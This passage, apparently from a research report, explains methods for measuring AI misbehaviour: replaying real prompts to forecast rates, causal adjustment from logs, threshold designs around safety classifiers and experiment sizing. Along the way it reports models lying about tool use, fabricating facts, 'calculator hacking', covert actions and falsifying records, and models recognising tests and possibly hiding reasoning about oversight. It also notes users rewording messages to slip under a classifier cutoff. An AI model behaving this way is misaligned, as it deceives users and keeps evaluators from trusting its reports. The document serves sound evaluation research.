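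|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, whereas a developer who assumed no change would have missed a threefold increase. But in the average, this success was outweighed by the errors in the forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast implied that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was off by a factor of 21.

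The comparison with difficult prompts also changed as the team revised its work.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | p-value against previous rate | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before the release | 0.64 | 0.135 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The corrections fixed a mistake in the calculation for the difficult prompts and a mistyped production rate, both of which had favoured replay. Williams and colleagues found these mistakes after seeing the outcomes, so they say the final p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation, even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

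Replay also has to reveal unexpected kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search of simulated responses would have found it before that release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common and was found in retrospect.

### Separating prompt shift from differences in environment

A forecast from replay can be wrong because the new model's users send different prompts, or because the replay environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues tell these causes apart with one more replay, which is possible only after the release. Let R(5.4) be GPT-5.4's rate in production, R(5.4 on 5.2) its rate when it responds to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, and R(5.4 on 5.4) its rate when it responds again to prefixes from its own traffic.

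R(5.4) and R(5.4 on 5.4) have the same model and the same distribution of prefixes. Apart from chance, they can differ only because of the environment, for example because a web search returns something else in the replay. R(5.4 on 5.4) and R(5.4 on 5.2) have the same model and the same replay environment, so they differ because of the prefixes. Multiplying the two ratios gives the full forecasting error:

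R(5.4) / R(5.4 on 5.2) = [ R(5.4) / R(5.4 on 5.4) ] × [ R(5.4 on 5.4) / R(5.4 on 5.2) ]

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000 and the other two rates, in the order they were defined, are 30 and 15. The environment then contributes an error of 30 / 15 = 2 times and the prefixes contribute 15 / 10 = 1.5 times, so the forecast is off by a factor of 3. The errors can also cancel. If the forecast is 10 and the other two rates are 10 and 20, each source contributes an error of a factor of 2, but in opposite directions, so the forecast is exactly right even though the simulation is not realistic.

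The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The full error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software used to generate responses differed from the production version, and they say they have since fixed this.

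The same limit helps in interpreting the rise in emotional reliance from 12.6 to 32.1, whose cause could not be determined from the production rates alone. GPT-5.4's rate on the older prompts was only 10.6, about a third of its rate in production. A change in prompts can account for at most a 2.5-fold difference, so at least a small part of the gap came from the environment or from chance. The replay gives no sign that GPT-5.4 was worse than its predecessor on the old mix, but an environment that suppressed this behaviour could have hidden a real deterioration.

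OpenAI sees the importance of the environment as good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. That seems right for forecasting. But if prompts alone can raise a rate by a factor of 2.5 from one deployment to the next, a before-and-after comparison can miss a 60% improvement in the model. Most categories shifted less, and chance may have inflated the largest figure, since it is the most extreme of 20.

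The prefix ratio does not show why the prompts changed. GPT-5.4's prefixes include new topics and new users, but also GPT-5.4's own earlier answers and people's reactions to them, so the model itself may have caused part of the shift. Because rates also drift within a deployment, the researchers suggest taking prefixes from the most recent weeks, which should reduce the part of the shift due to the passage of time.

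### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to production prompts, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues used three GPT-5 models to write new final responses to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the 2023 and 2024 collection that Kireyev used. The misbehavior rates in these replays differed from the later production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

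These average results are good for conversations two or three years old, but some individual errors are large. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. An outsider could use such a forecast to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to verify a claimed reduction of 65%.

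WildChat works worst for behaviour that depends on tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in the six most tool-dependent categories were about 37 times those in the others. They also report an average error of only a factor of 3.6 across all misalignment categories, so the larger figure is probably due to a few extreme cases or a different way of averaging.

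Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning, which the grader uses to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding the reasoning increased the average error in the misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0 times. The increase was largest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll generated their responses with OpenAI's full set of production safeguards, but an outside researcher who sends the same prompts through the API (the interface for programmers) gets the model without ChatGPT's system prompt or routing. If the intervention was a routing rule, the researcher's replay would not test it.

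Public prompts allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag responses as misaligned. The resulting ranking of the models closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same ranking with o3 as the grader, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

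### What a replay leaves out

A replay of single responses ends before the user reacts, so it misses how the model changes what users do next, such as retrying after a refusal. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. But simulating more turns requires another model to play the user, and that model may not adapt as people do.

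The stored conversations also contain the old model's responses. Suppose the old model agreed to play a violent character, and ten messages later the user asks for something dangerous. The new model might have declined the role at the start, but in the replay it has to continue a conversation in which it apparently accepted. The replay then overstates the new model's failures. It can also understate them, if the old model's careful early answers steer a conversation to safety that the new model would have mishandled from the start. An evaluator can check for this by replaying only opening prompts, which have no earlier responses, but this misses harms that develop over a long conversation.

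Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce. A programming agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and the files have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the evaluation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' replies for about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services.

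They then showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated sessions. The judge picked the simulated session as the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% is chance. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, so a different judge might do better. As a more direct check, they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself and got misalignment rates close to the real ones. The sample included only sessions for which they had the complete code, and those sessions may be simpler than the rest.

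Replay can't evaluate uses that did not exist before the launch, such as the voice mode in the earlier example. It also can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Finally, a replay covers only the settings that the evaluator runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, retrained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, 75% of which was subtly harmful. He then tested this model and a version trained only on correct advice with the same questions about whether they would seek more resources or power than a task needs. When the models reasoned before answering, their shares of acceptable answers differed by 1.2 percentage points, which is well within chance variation. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 30.4 points.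 An evaluator who replayed prompts only with reasoning on, the default setting, would have found no problem, while users who turned it off to save time would have received many more unacceptable answers.

### Models that recognise a test

A comparison between two models can be confounded even when the prompts are identical. If only one model treats a prompt as a test, the two models are responding in different settings.

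In an earlier project, OpenAI reported that special training had reduced its o3 model's covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across a set of tests. It cautioned that models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have confounded the result. The model may have behaved better everywhere or only in tests.

How often a model recognises that it is being tested can change quickly between versions. According to OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), the share of alignment tests in which o3's written reasoning mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stretch of training, before any safety training. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of conversations when it doesn't recognise a test and in 1% when it does. The same increase in recognition would lower the measured rate of misbehaviour from 9.8% to 8.1%, an apparent improvement of 17%, with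 no change in how the model treats real users.

In several of OpenAI's tests, however, the model reasoned about graders and oversight increasingly often but misbehaved as much as before. Evaluators also can't rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal whether it is thinking about oversight. In a test about falsifying records, later training reduced reasoning about oversight from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it.

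Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues. Williams and colleagues measured the recognition of tests by GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Production | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the transcript, calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

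The figures in the first row come from asking the model directly about a finished conversation, so they measure what it could detect, not what it was thinking at the time. The other rows depend on what it chose to write. On all three measures, replay is far closer to production than to traditional tests. This is one of the method's clearest advantages, at least for chat. With agents, odd tool results can provide other clues that the Model is being tested.

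### Why the old model has to be replayed too

Comparing the new model's replay rate with the old model's known production rate is the quickest way to use a replay, but it mixes the effect of the new model with the effect of the replay environment. For harassment, GPT-5.2's rate was 56.0 per 100,000 in production and 37.6 in replay, and GPT-5.4's replay rate was 36.5. GPT-5.4's replay rate was therefore 35% below GPT-5.2's production rate but 3% below its replay rate, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the replay environment. GPT-5.4's production rate was 13% higher than GPT-5.2's.

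With a replay of the old model as well, an evaluator can split a before-and-after change into three parts:

R(new) / R(old) = [ R(new on old) / R(old on old) ] × [ R(new on new) / R(new on old) ] × [ E(new) / E(old) ]

The first ratio is the effect of the model on the old mix of prompts, and the second is the effect of the change in prompts. E is a model's production rate divided by its replay rate on its own prompts, so the third ratio is 1 if the environment distorts both replays equally. The formula is exact because the extra terms cancel.

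For example, suppose the production rate falls from 20 to 15 per 100,000. In replays, the old model has a rate of 16 on its own prompts, while the new model has a rate of 8 on the old prompts and 12 on the new ones. The model's effect is 8 / 16 = 0.5, and the prompts' effect is 12 / 8 = 1.5. Both values of E are 1.25, so they cancel, and the product of the two effects is 0.75, which matches the 25% fall that the developer measured. The new model halved the rate on the same prompts, but the measured fall was only half as large because the new prompts were harder. Comparing the new model's replay rate of 8 with the old production rate of 20 would have given a fall of 60%.

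Replaying the old model also shows how much responses change by chance. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, demonstrate the need for such a baseline in a related kind of experiment, which edits one detail of a prompt and records whether the answer changes. A model changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when they changed the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they reworded a sentence without changing its meaning. The difference was well within chance, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender bias. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style. Against the rewording baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce.

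Even when compared against the baseline, Yang and colleagues' results still showed clear gender bias in a task where a model guesses people's occupations from their biographies. Their experiments vary the prompt and keep the model fixed, the reverse of a replay. The closest equivalent of their baseline for a replay is another check they ran, in which they repeatedly sent an unchanged prompt to the same model.

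If a model has a 5% chance of failing on each prompt, two runs will disagree on an average of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of prompts, even though the expected failure rate is 5% in both. Most prompts that fail in the first run will pass in the second. The same selection effect favours a new model on test sets built from an old model's failures. An evaluator who replays only conversations in which the old model misbehaved should therefore rerun the old model on them and compare the new model with that second run.

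Chen and colleagues included a small check for random variation in their 2023 comparison of model versions. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June versions. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so random variation between runs doesn't explain most of the difference between versions.

Kaplan routinely compares a model with itself, a check he calls a null test. He had 40 models and configurations answer the same 180 questions twice. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Moving an unchanged model to a different server also shifted its results by up to about 3 points. Evaluators should therefore run the old and new models side by side on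 the same equipment rather than compare a new replay with one saved months ago.

Replaying prompts requires access to the old model. A developer can keep a copy, but outsiders depend on what the company continues to offer, and Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months. As with Vicuna-13b, a model's name is not enough to identify it. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Both tests used the same API name, which the provider could redirect to an updated version.

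## How well adjustment recovers the result of a randomised experiment

Sometimes an evaluator can't replay prompts, because the old model is no longer available or the outcome is something users do later. Adjusted logs may then be the only evidence. The evaluator can't tell from the logs alone how wrong an adjusted estimate is, but researchers can measure the error in settings where someone has also run an experiment. In this method, called a within-study comparison, researchers replace the experiment's control group with untreated people from another source. They then adjust for the recorded covariates and compare the adjusted estimate with the experiment's result.

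### Job training and earnings

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison of this kind in 1986. The National Supported Work programme gave up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, and a random draw decided who got a place. In the experiment, training raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886. LaLonde then replaced the experiment's control group with men from two national surveys, who had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 on average in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. He tried seven estimators on six versions of the comparison group. The estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative.

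*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) repeats the exercise with modern estimators, including double machine learning. It uses a subset of the men, 185 trainees and 260 experimental controls, for whom 1974 earnings are also available. Imbens and Xu also trim the samples by dropping men who have no close counterpart in the other group. This removes some trainees, so the experimental result changes.

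| Comparison group | Experiment | Unadjusted difference | Adjusted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, 15,922 men | $1,794 | −$8,497 | all positive, several close to the experiment |
| First survey, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,483 | centred on the experiment |
| Second survey, 2,490 men | $1,794 | −$15,204 | $4 to $2,420 |
| Second survey, trimmed | $306 | −$1,505 | all negative |

With the first survey, adjustment removed an error of about $10,000. With the second, trimming brought the estimators into closer agreement, but on a negative effect. (The samples were too small to rule out the experimental figure.)

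Imbens and Xu suspect that even the first survey's success was luck, because it failed a placebo test, which estimates the treatment's effect on something it can't have changed. They used earnings in 1975, before the training began. The true effect is zero, yet every estimator gave a large loss with either survey, and trimming did not remove it. When Imbens and Xu used LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the modern estimates were negative.

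An estimate could also match the experiment's average effect but misstate how the effect varied among trainees. In the experiment, estimated effects for different kinds of trainee ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the untrimmed first survey, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter of trainees appeared to lose from the training. Similarly, an evaluator who correctly estimated a safeguard's overall effect from logs could still be badly wrong about which users it helped.

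Evaluators can run placebo tests on model logs. If users adopt an optional new model at different times, evaluators can compare later adopters with non-adopters in the month before the model existed, adjusting for the same covariates. A difference in their undesired-response rates would suggest that the covariates do not fully explain who adopts. For a launch to everyone, evaluators can instead compare rates before and after dates with no intervention. Long histories make these tests stronger. Imbens and Xu also reanalyse a survey of lottery players that includes six years of earlier earnings, and the adjusted comparison easily passes the placebo test.

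### Advertising on Facebook

Online advertising is closer to a chatbot, because a platform logs a great deal about each user and software decides who gets the treatment. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) uses 563 advertising experiments run on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. Some tested several campaigns at once, so there are 663 pairs of treatment and control groups. Most measured several outcomes, which brings the total to 1,673 comparisons. The median experiment lasted 30 days and covered 7.4 million users, with 10% of them in a control group that never saw the advertisement.

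The researchers ignored the control group to imitate an advertiser without an experiment. Within the treatment group, they compared users who had seen the advertisement (typically 77%) with those who had not (23%). They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, including past purchases and Facebook's prediction of whether a user would respond. They did this with double machine learning and, separately, with stratified matching, which compares users with similar predicted chances of seeing the advertisement. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which an advertisement raised the rate of an outcome among people who saw it.

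| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Stratified matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Going by the medians, double machine learning overstated the effect by a factor of about three to five. Its estimate differed significantly from the experiment's in 75% of the 1,673 comparisons, and the estimate from matching did so in 89%. A 2019 study by Gordon and other colleagues had applied traditional methods to 15 Facebook experiments. The later study used far more covariates and a newer estimator, but these were not enough to solve the problem.

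Gordon and colleagues think the errors come more from the data than from the models. Each time a user opens Facebook, an auction decides which advertisement appears, based on bids and predictions that change from moment to moment. Platforms typically don't store all of these bids and predictions. People who use Facebook more see more advertisements, and they are also more active elsewhere online, so they would buy more even without the advertisements.

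### Past behaviour as a covariate

Adjustment worked much better in another study of Facebook. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, examined how information and media spread between users. Friends tend to have similar interests, so they often share the same things without influencing each other. The researchers compared 677 million non-experimental observations with 220 million from a randomised experiment.

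The unadjusted estimate overstated peer effects by 320%. Adjusting for demographics and other commonly used variables removed little of this bias. Adjusting for earlier behaviour closely related to the behaviour under study removed 91% of it, which would leave an overestimate of about 29%. Adjusting for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97% of the bias, leaving an overestimate of less than 10%, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's.

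Both studies had thousands of covariates, so the number of covariates can't explain the contrast with advertising. A more likely reason is that past sharing reveals the interests that make friends alike, whereas past purchases reveal only part of what an ad auction responds to at a given moment. For a chatbot, the equivalent of past sharing would be each user's record of the same kind of request before the launch, such as how often they had asked about self-harm. Country and subscription plan are closer to the demographics that did so little to reduce the bias.

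### How far the analogy with model logs goes

The advertising errors look enormous partly because the true effects are small. If the true lift is 5% and the estimate is 24%, the analyst has put the rate without the advertisement at 1.05 / 1.24, or 85% of its real value. For early steps the figure is 1.29 / 1.83, or 70%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the medians may come from different campaigns. An error as large as the second would hide a modest improvement from a safeguard but not a very large one. If an evaluator put the rate of undesired responses without the safeguard 30% too low, a true fall of 65% would look like a fall of 50%, and a true fall of 20% would look like a rise of 14%.

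Model logs have one clear advantage over advertising logs when the outcome is the model's first response, because a developer can store everything that affects that response. The other studies measured what people did, and much of what influences people is never logged.

A launch to everyone is also harder to adjust for than advertising, because the data being compared come from different weeks. On Facebook, people who saw an advertisement and people who didn't were using the site in the same weeks. Logs from before and after a launch may be more like LaLonde's surveys, which drew on a different population. The direction of the error is harder to predict too. Advertising software targets people who are likely to buy, which pushes estimates upwards, but traffic after a launch can be either riskier or safer than before.

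### When users choose the model

Many services let people pick a model, which creates the kind of selection that made adjustment fail in advertising. Jin and Syrgkanis show how combining a small experiment with a replay can overcome this problem.

Suppose half of all readers prefer short summaries. They score short summaries 0.9 out of 1 and long ones 0.5, while the other readers score short summaries 0.5 and long ones 0.7. If everyone used a concise model, its average score would be 0.7, and if everyone used a wordy model, its average would be 0.6. But 90% of each group choose the model that suits them, so in the logs the concise model averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 and the wordy model averages 0.68. The gap in the logs is therefore 0.18, although the true gap is 0.10.

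Replaying every article through both models doesn't correct this, because the new summaries still need scores, and scores from the logs would come mostly from readers who like that kind of summary. A replay is enough if a fixed grader scores each response from the prompt and the text alone. A randomised experiment is needed when the outcome is the user's own judgement or what happened to the user afterwards.

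The method uses three sources of data: a large log in which users chose their model, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and a replay of stored prompts through each model. Let X be the context, meaning everything the model receives, U the unrecorded state of the user, A the model, M its output and Y the score. Let r(x, m) be the average score that output m received in context x during the experiment. The theorem says that the value of model a in context x is

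q(x, a) = average of r(x, M) over the outputs M that model a produces when replayed on x

and that the model's overall value is the average of q(x, a) over contexts. It needs five assumptions:

1. The experiment assigns models at random, regardless of who the user is.
2. The replay produces each output as often as the real model would, and only outputs that could also have occurred in the experiment.
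3. A given user in a given context would score a given output in the same way in the logs, in the experiment and after a full launch.
4. Once the context and the model are fixed, the user's unrecorded state has no influence on the output.
5. The experiment's contexts have the same mix as the traffic of interest.

The causal diagram also includes the assumption that the choice of model affects the score only through the output. This assumption fails if users give higher marks because they recognise a model's name.

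The proof takes four steps. The first assumption implies that people in the experiment who received a particular model are no different from others with the same context, and the fourth implies the same of people who received a particular output from that model. So r(x, m) is an average over ordinary users, not over those who like such outputs. The third assumption implies that the same scores would apply if everybody used the model. The second lets the analyst replace the model's real outputs with replayed ones, which gives q(x, a), and the fifth lets the analyst average over the experiment's contexts to get the overall value.

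In the example, the experiment gives 0.7 for short summaries and 0.6 for long ones. In the replay, the concise model writes short summaries and the wordy one writes long ones, so the estimated gap is 0.10, equal to the true gap.

The proof doesn't use the logs. In principle the replay isn't essential either, because the average score of each randomly assigned model already estimates that model's value. But a small experiment has few scores per model and hardly any per context. With a replay, a score given to one model's output can also help estimate the value of another model that writes something similar.

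### Six estimators on summaries and code

Logs can still make the estimates more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six ways of predicting scores, which differ in how much they rely on the logs. One of them, cross-validated causal inference (CVCI), fits a single regression to both sources by minimising

(1 − λ) × average squared error in the experiment + λ × average squared error in the logs

plus a penalty on large coefficients. It chooses λ, the weight on the logs, by checking predictions against experimental data that it held back.

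The estimators were tested on summaries that 20 systems wrote of 48 difficult news articles, with another model as the judge. The task was to recommend the best system for each article. Regret is the score lost by following the recommendation instead of picking the truly best system. The table covers 48 settings, which differ in the amount of data, the strength of confounding and the definition of the score.

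| Estimator | Use of the logs | Use of the experiment | Average rank | Regret above the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | fits scores jointly with the experiment | fits scores and sets the weight on the logs | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Logs only | fits scores | none | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | none | fits scores | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | fits a first prediction | estimates a correction to it | 3.21 | 7.9% |
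| CVCI-Residual | fits a first prediction and helps correct it | helps correct the prediction | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation | supplies a compact set of text features | fits scores on those features | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The logs helped most when randomised scores were scarce. With 2,000 logged scores and 20 randomised ones, average regret was 0.0128 for CVCI and 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised scores, the experiment alone had slightly lower regret, 0.0121 compared with 0.0128. These differences are small compared with the noise. The experiment-only method ignores the logs, so the number of logged scores should not affect its regret, but with 20 randomised scores its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with 2,000 logged scores and 0.0140 in those with 20,000.

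For someone evaluating a safety intervention, the average value of each model matters more than the best choice for each article, and the methods ranked very differently when estimating that average. With 20,000 logged scores and between 100 and 800 randomised ones, the representation method was the most accurate, with a typical error of 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. CVCI and the logs-only method had errors of 0.048, and the experiment-only method had an error of 0.084. Using the experiment to correct the logs-only estimate reduced its error to 0.031 when there were 800 randomised scores.

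The coding test used real software problems and stored attempts by AI agents to fix them. Jin and Syrgkanis varied the weight the score gave to whether the fix worked, as opposed to qualities such as the size of the change. When that weight was zero, the representation method was among the best, with a regret 0.0039 lower than the better of CVCI and the logs-only method. At 25% it was level with them, and at 100% its regret was 0.0415 higher, because its features described the form of a change and contained little information about whether the change worked. A developer who builds features from user ratings could have the same trouble predicting rare harms.

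Neither test checks the theorem itself. The outputs and their scores were real, but the researchers created both the logs and the experiments by resampling the same stored outputs. In a further simulation with known true values, CVCI had the lowest regret at all six levels of confounding when there were 20,000 logged scores and 20 randomised ones. With 100 randomised scores instead, the experiment-only method had the lowest regret at five of the six levels. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised test.

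### Why logs can still identify the effect of a refusal

The theorem is compatible with Kireyev's use of logs alone to estimate whether users leave after a refusal, because the two studies have different treatments. For Jin and Syrgkanis, the treatment is the model, which the user chooses. Kireyev's treatment is a refusal, and he compares conversations with the same model and similar prompts, where the random sampling of words partly determines whether the model refuses.

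Kireyev's argument relies on something close to the fourth assumption of the theorem, that the user's hidden state doesn't affect the output once the context and model are fixed. If it holds, people who were refused and people who got an answer to the same prompt are alike, even though all of them chose that model. Comparing the two groups then shows the effect of a refusal on that model's users, but not how a different model's users would react or which model is better overall.

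### Assignment by threshold

A safety classifier can create another kind of natural experiment. Many safeguards give each message a risk score and act on those that score above a cutoff. Messages just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, so a jump in the outcome at that point is probably an effect of the safeguard. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, and Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West used it to study automated moderation on Facebook.

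Suppose a chatbot sends messages with a score of at least 0.80 to a safer model. Across all traffic, 9% of responses to messages above the cutoff are undesired and 1% of those below it, so routing looks harmful. Close to the cutoff, the rate is 6% just below and 4% just above. If the system always follows the rule, routing lowers the rate by 2 percentage points for messages near 0.80. If it follows the rule imperfectly, the analyst divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the share of messages routed:

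effect at the cutoff = (rate just above − rate just below) / (share routed just above − share routed just below)

When 90% of messages just above the cutoff and 10% of those just below it are routed, the effect is −2 / 0.8 = −2.5 points. Messages on both sides arrive on the same days, so news and holidays affect them equally.

The developer has to store the exact score, the cutoff and the classifier version, because a log that records only "flagged" or "not flagged" is useless for this purpose. The score should depend only on what came before the response. No other safeguard, such as a crisis hotline, can start at the same cutoff. The grader of the responses should also be separate from the classifier.

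Users can spoil the comparison by rewording a message until it gets through. Messages from persistent users then cluster just below the 0.80 cutoff, so an unusual number of scores slightly under it would be a warning sign. Analysing only each user's first attempt should remove most of this problem.

The estimate applies only near the cutoff, while the most dangerous messages may score 0.99. The design also can't evaluate a retrained model that answers every message. A developer could somewhat widen the range of scores the estimate covers by giving each account a random cutoff between 0.70 and 0.90. This would be a small experiment on borderline messages only, where the need for the safeguard is least clear.

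### Holdout groups, ethics and interference

A holdout group is a random set of accounts that stays on the old system after everyone else has moved to the new one. It gives the most direct estimate of the new system's effect, but it withholds a safeguard from people who might need it. Withholding the safeguard is easier to defend when nobody knows whether it works, when the holdout is short, and when the developer will end the holdout early if the old system does clearly worse.

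Experiments on refusals are harder to justify. As Kireyev points out, testing a refusal policy means deliberately answering risky requests that the policy would have refused. Companies that build products on another firm's model often can't run the test, because they don't control its refusals. Switching to another provider changes the model's abilities, style, speed and cost as well as its refusals. Nobody can now run an experiment on how users reacted to a model that has since been withdrawn.

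Experiments can also go wrong when users influence each other. Gordon and colleagues expect little of this interference in advertising, but chatbot users share prompts. If only 5% of accounts have a new filter, few people have a reason to look for a way round it, and a trial might show that it halves dangerous responses. After a full launch many more people will look, and the first successful phrase may spread within days. The trial's result, though correct for a small release, would then overstate the filter's benefit. Randomising whole companies or countries keeps more of the sharing within one group but leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

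### Counting rare failures

A standard formula gives the size of experiment that a rare failure requires. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of messages in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. To detect a fall from 10 to 5 per 100,000, an evaluator needs 7.85 × 0.00015 / 0.00005², or about 470,000 independent messages per group. They would contain about 47 failures on the old system and 24 on the new one.

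If each user sends 20 messages and the outcomes of the same user's messages have a correlation of 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 920,000 messages per group. A large chatbot handles that many in minutes, so most of the effort goes into grading them.

A developer could reduce the amount of grading by adapting a method from Facebook's advertising experiments. For users in the control group, the advertisement still takes part in the auction, but if it wins, Facebook shows them the runner-up instead. Facebook therefore knows when the advertisement would have appeared. A developer could likewise run one fixed classifier on the opening prompts of both groups and grade only the responses to prompts that it flags. Because accounts are randomly assigned, the flagged prompts should be similar in both groups. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of prompts, and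 these account for 90% of failures under both systems. The failure rates among flagged prompts are then 0.9% and 0.45%, and about 5,200 graded responses per group are enough if they come from different users. The evaluator would still miss any new failures among the other 99% of prompts.

### Assignment and the conversation that follows

In a long chat, an experiment controls which system a person gets, but the person and the system produce the conversation together. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, give the example of a chatbot set up to be rude. A therapist assigned to it soon calms the exchange, while an internet troll answers with an insult and the hostility escalates. Their conversations differ because of traits that may also affect the outcome. Random assignment therefore identifies the effect of being given the rude chatbot, but identifying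 the effect of a rude conversation requires further assumptions.

A safety evaluator can easily confuse a comparison between randomised groups with a comparison within one of them. Suppose a randomised experiment compares an old model with a new one that suggests a break when a user seems distressed. The share of conversations with a later undesired response is 5% on the old model and 4% on the new one. Within the new group, that share is 12% among the fifth of conversations that contained the suggestion and 2% among the rest. Distressed users were already more likely to have difficult conversations, so this gap does not show that the suggestion does harm. Random assignment supports only the comparison between 5% and 4%, which measures the combined effect of all the differences between the two models.

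To isolate the effect of the suggestion, the developer would have to randomise again within conversations. When the new model was about to suggest a break for the first time in a conversation, the software would decide at random whether to allow it. The conversations with and without the suggestion would then have the same kinds of user and the same kinds of history up to that moment. A developer that only has to choose between the two models doesn't need this second experiment, because the effect of assignment is the effect of that choice.
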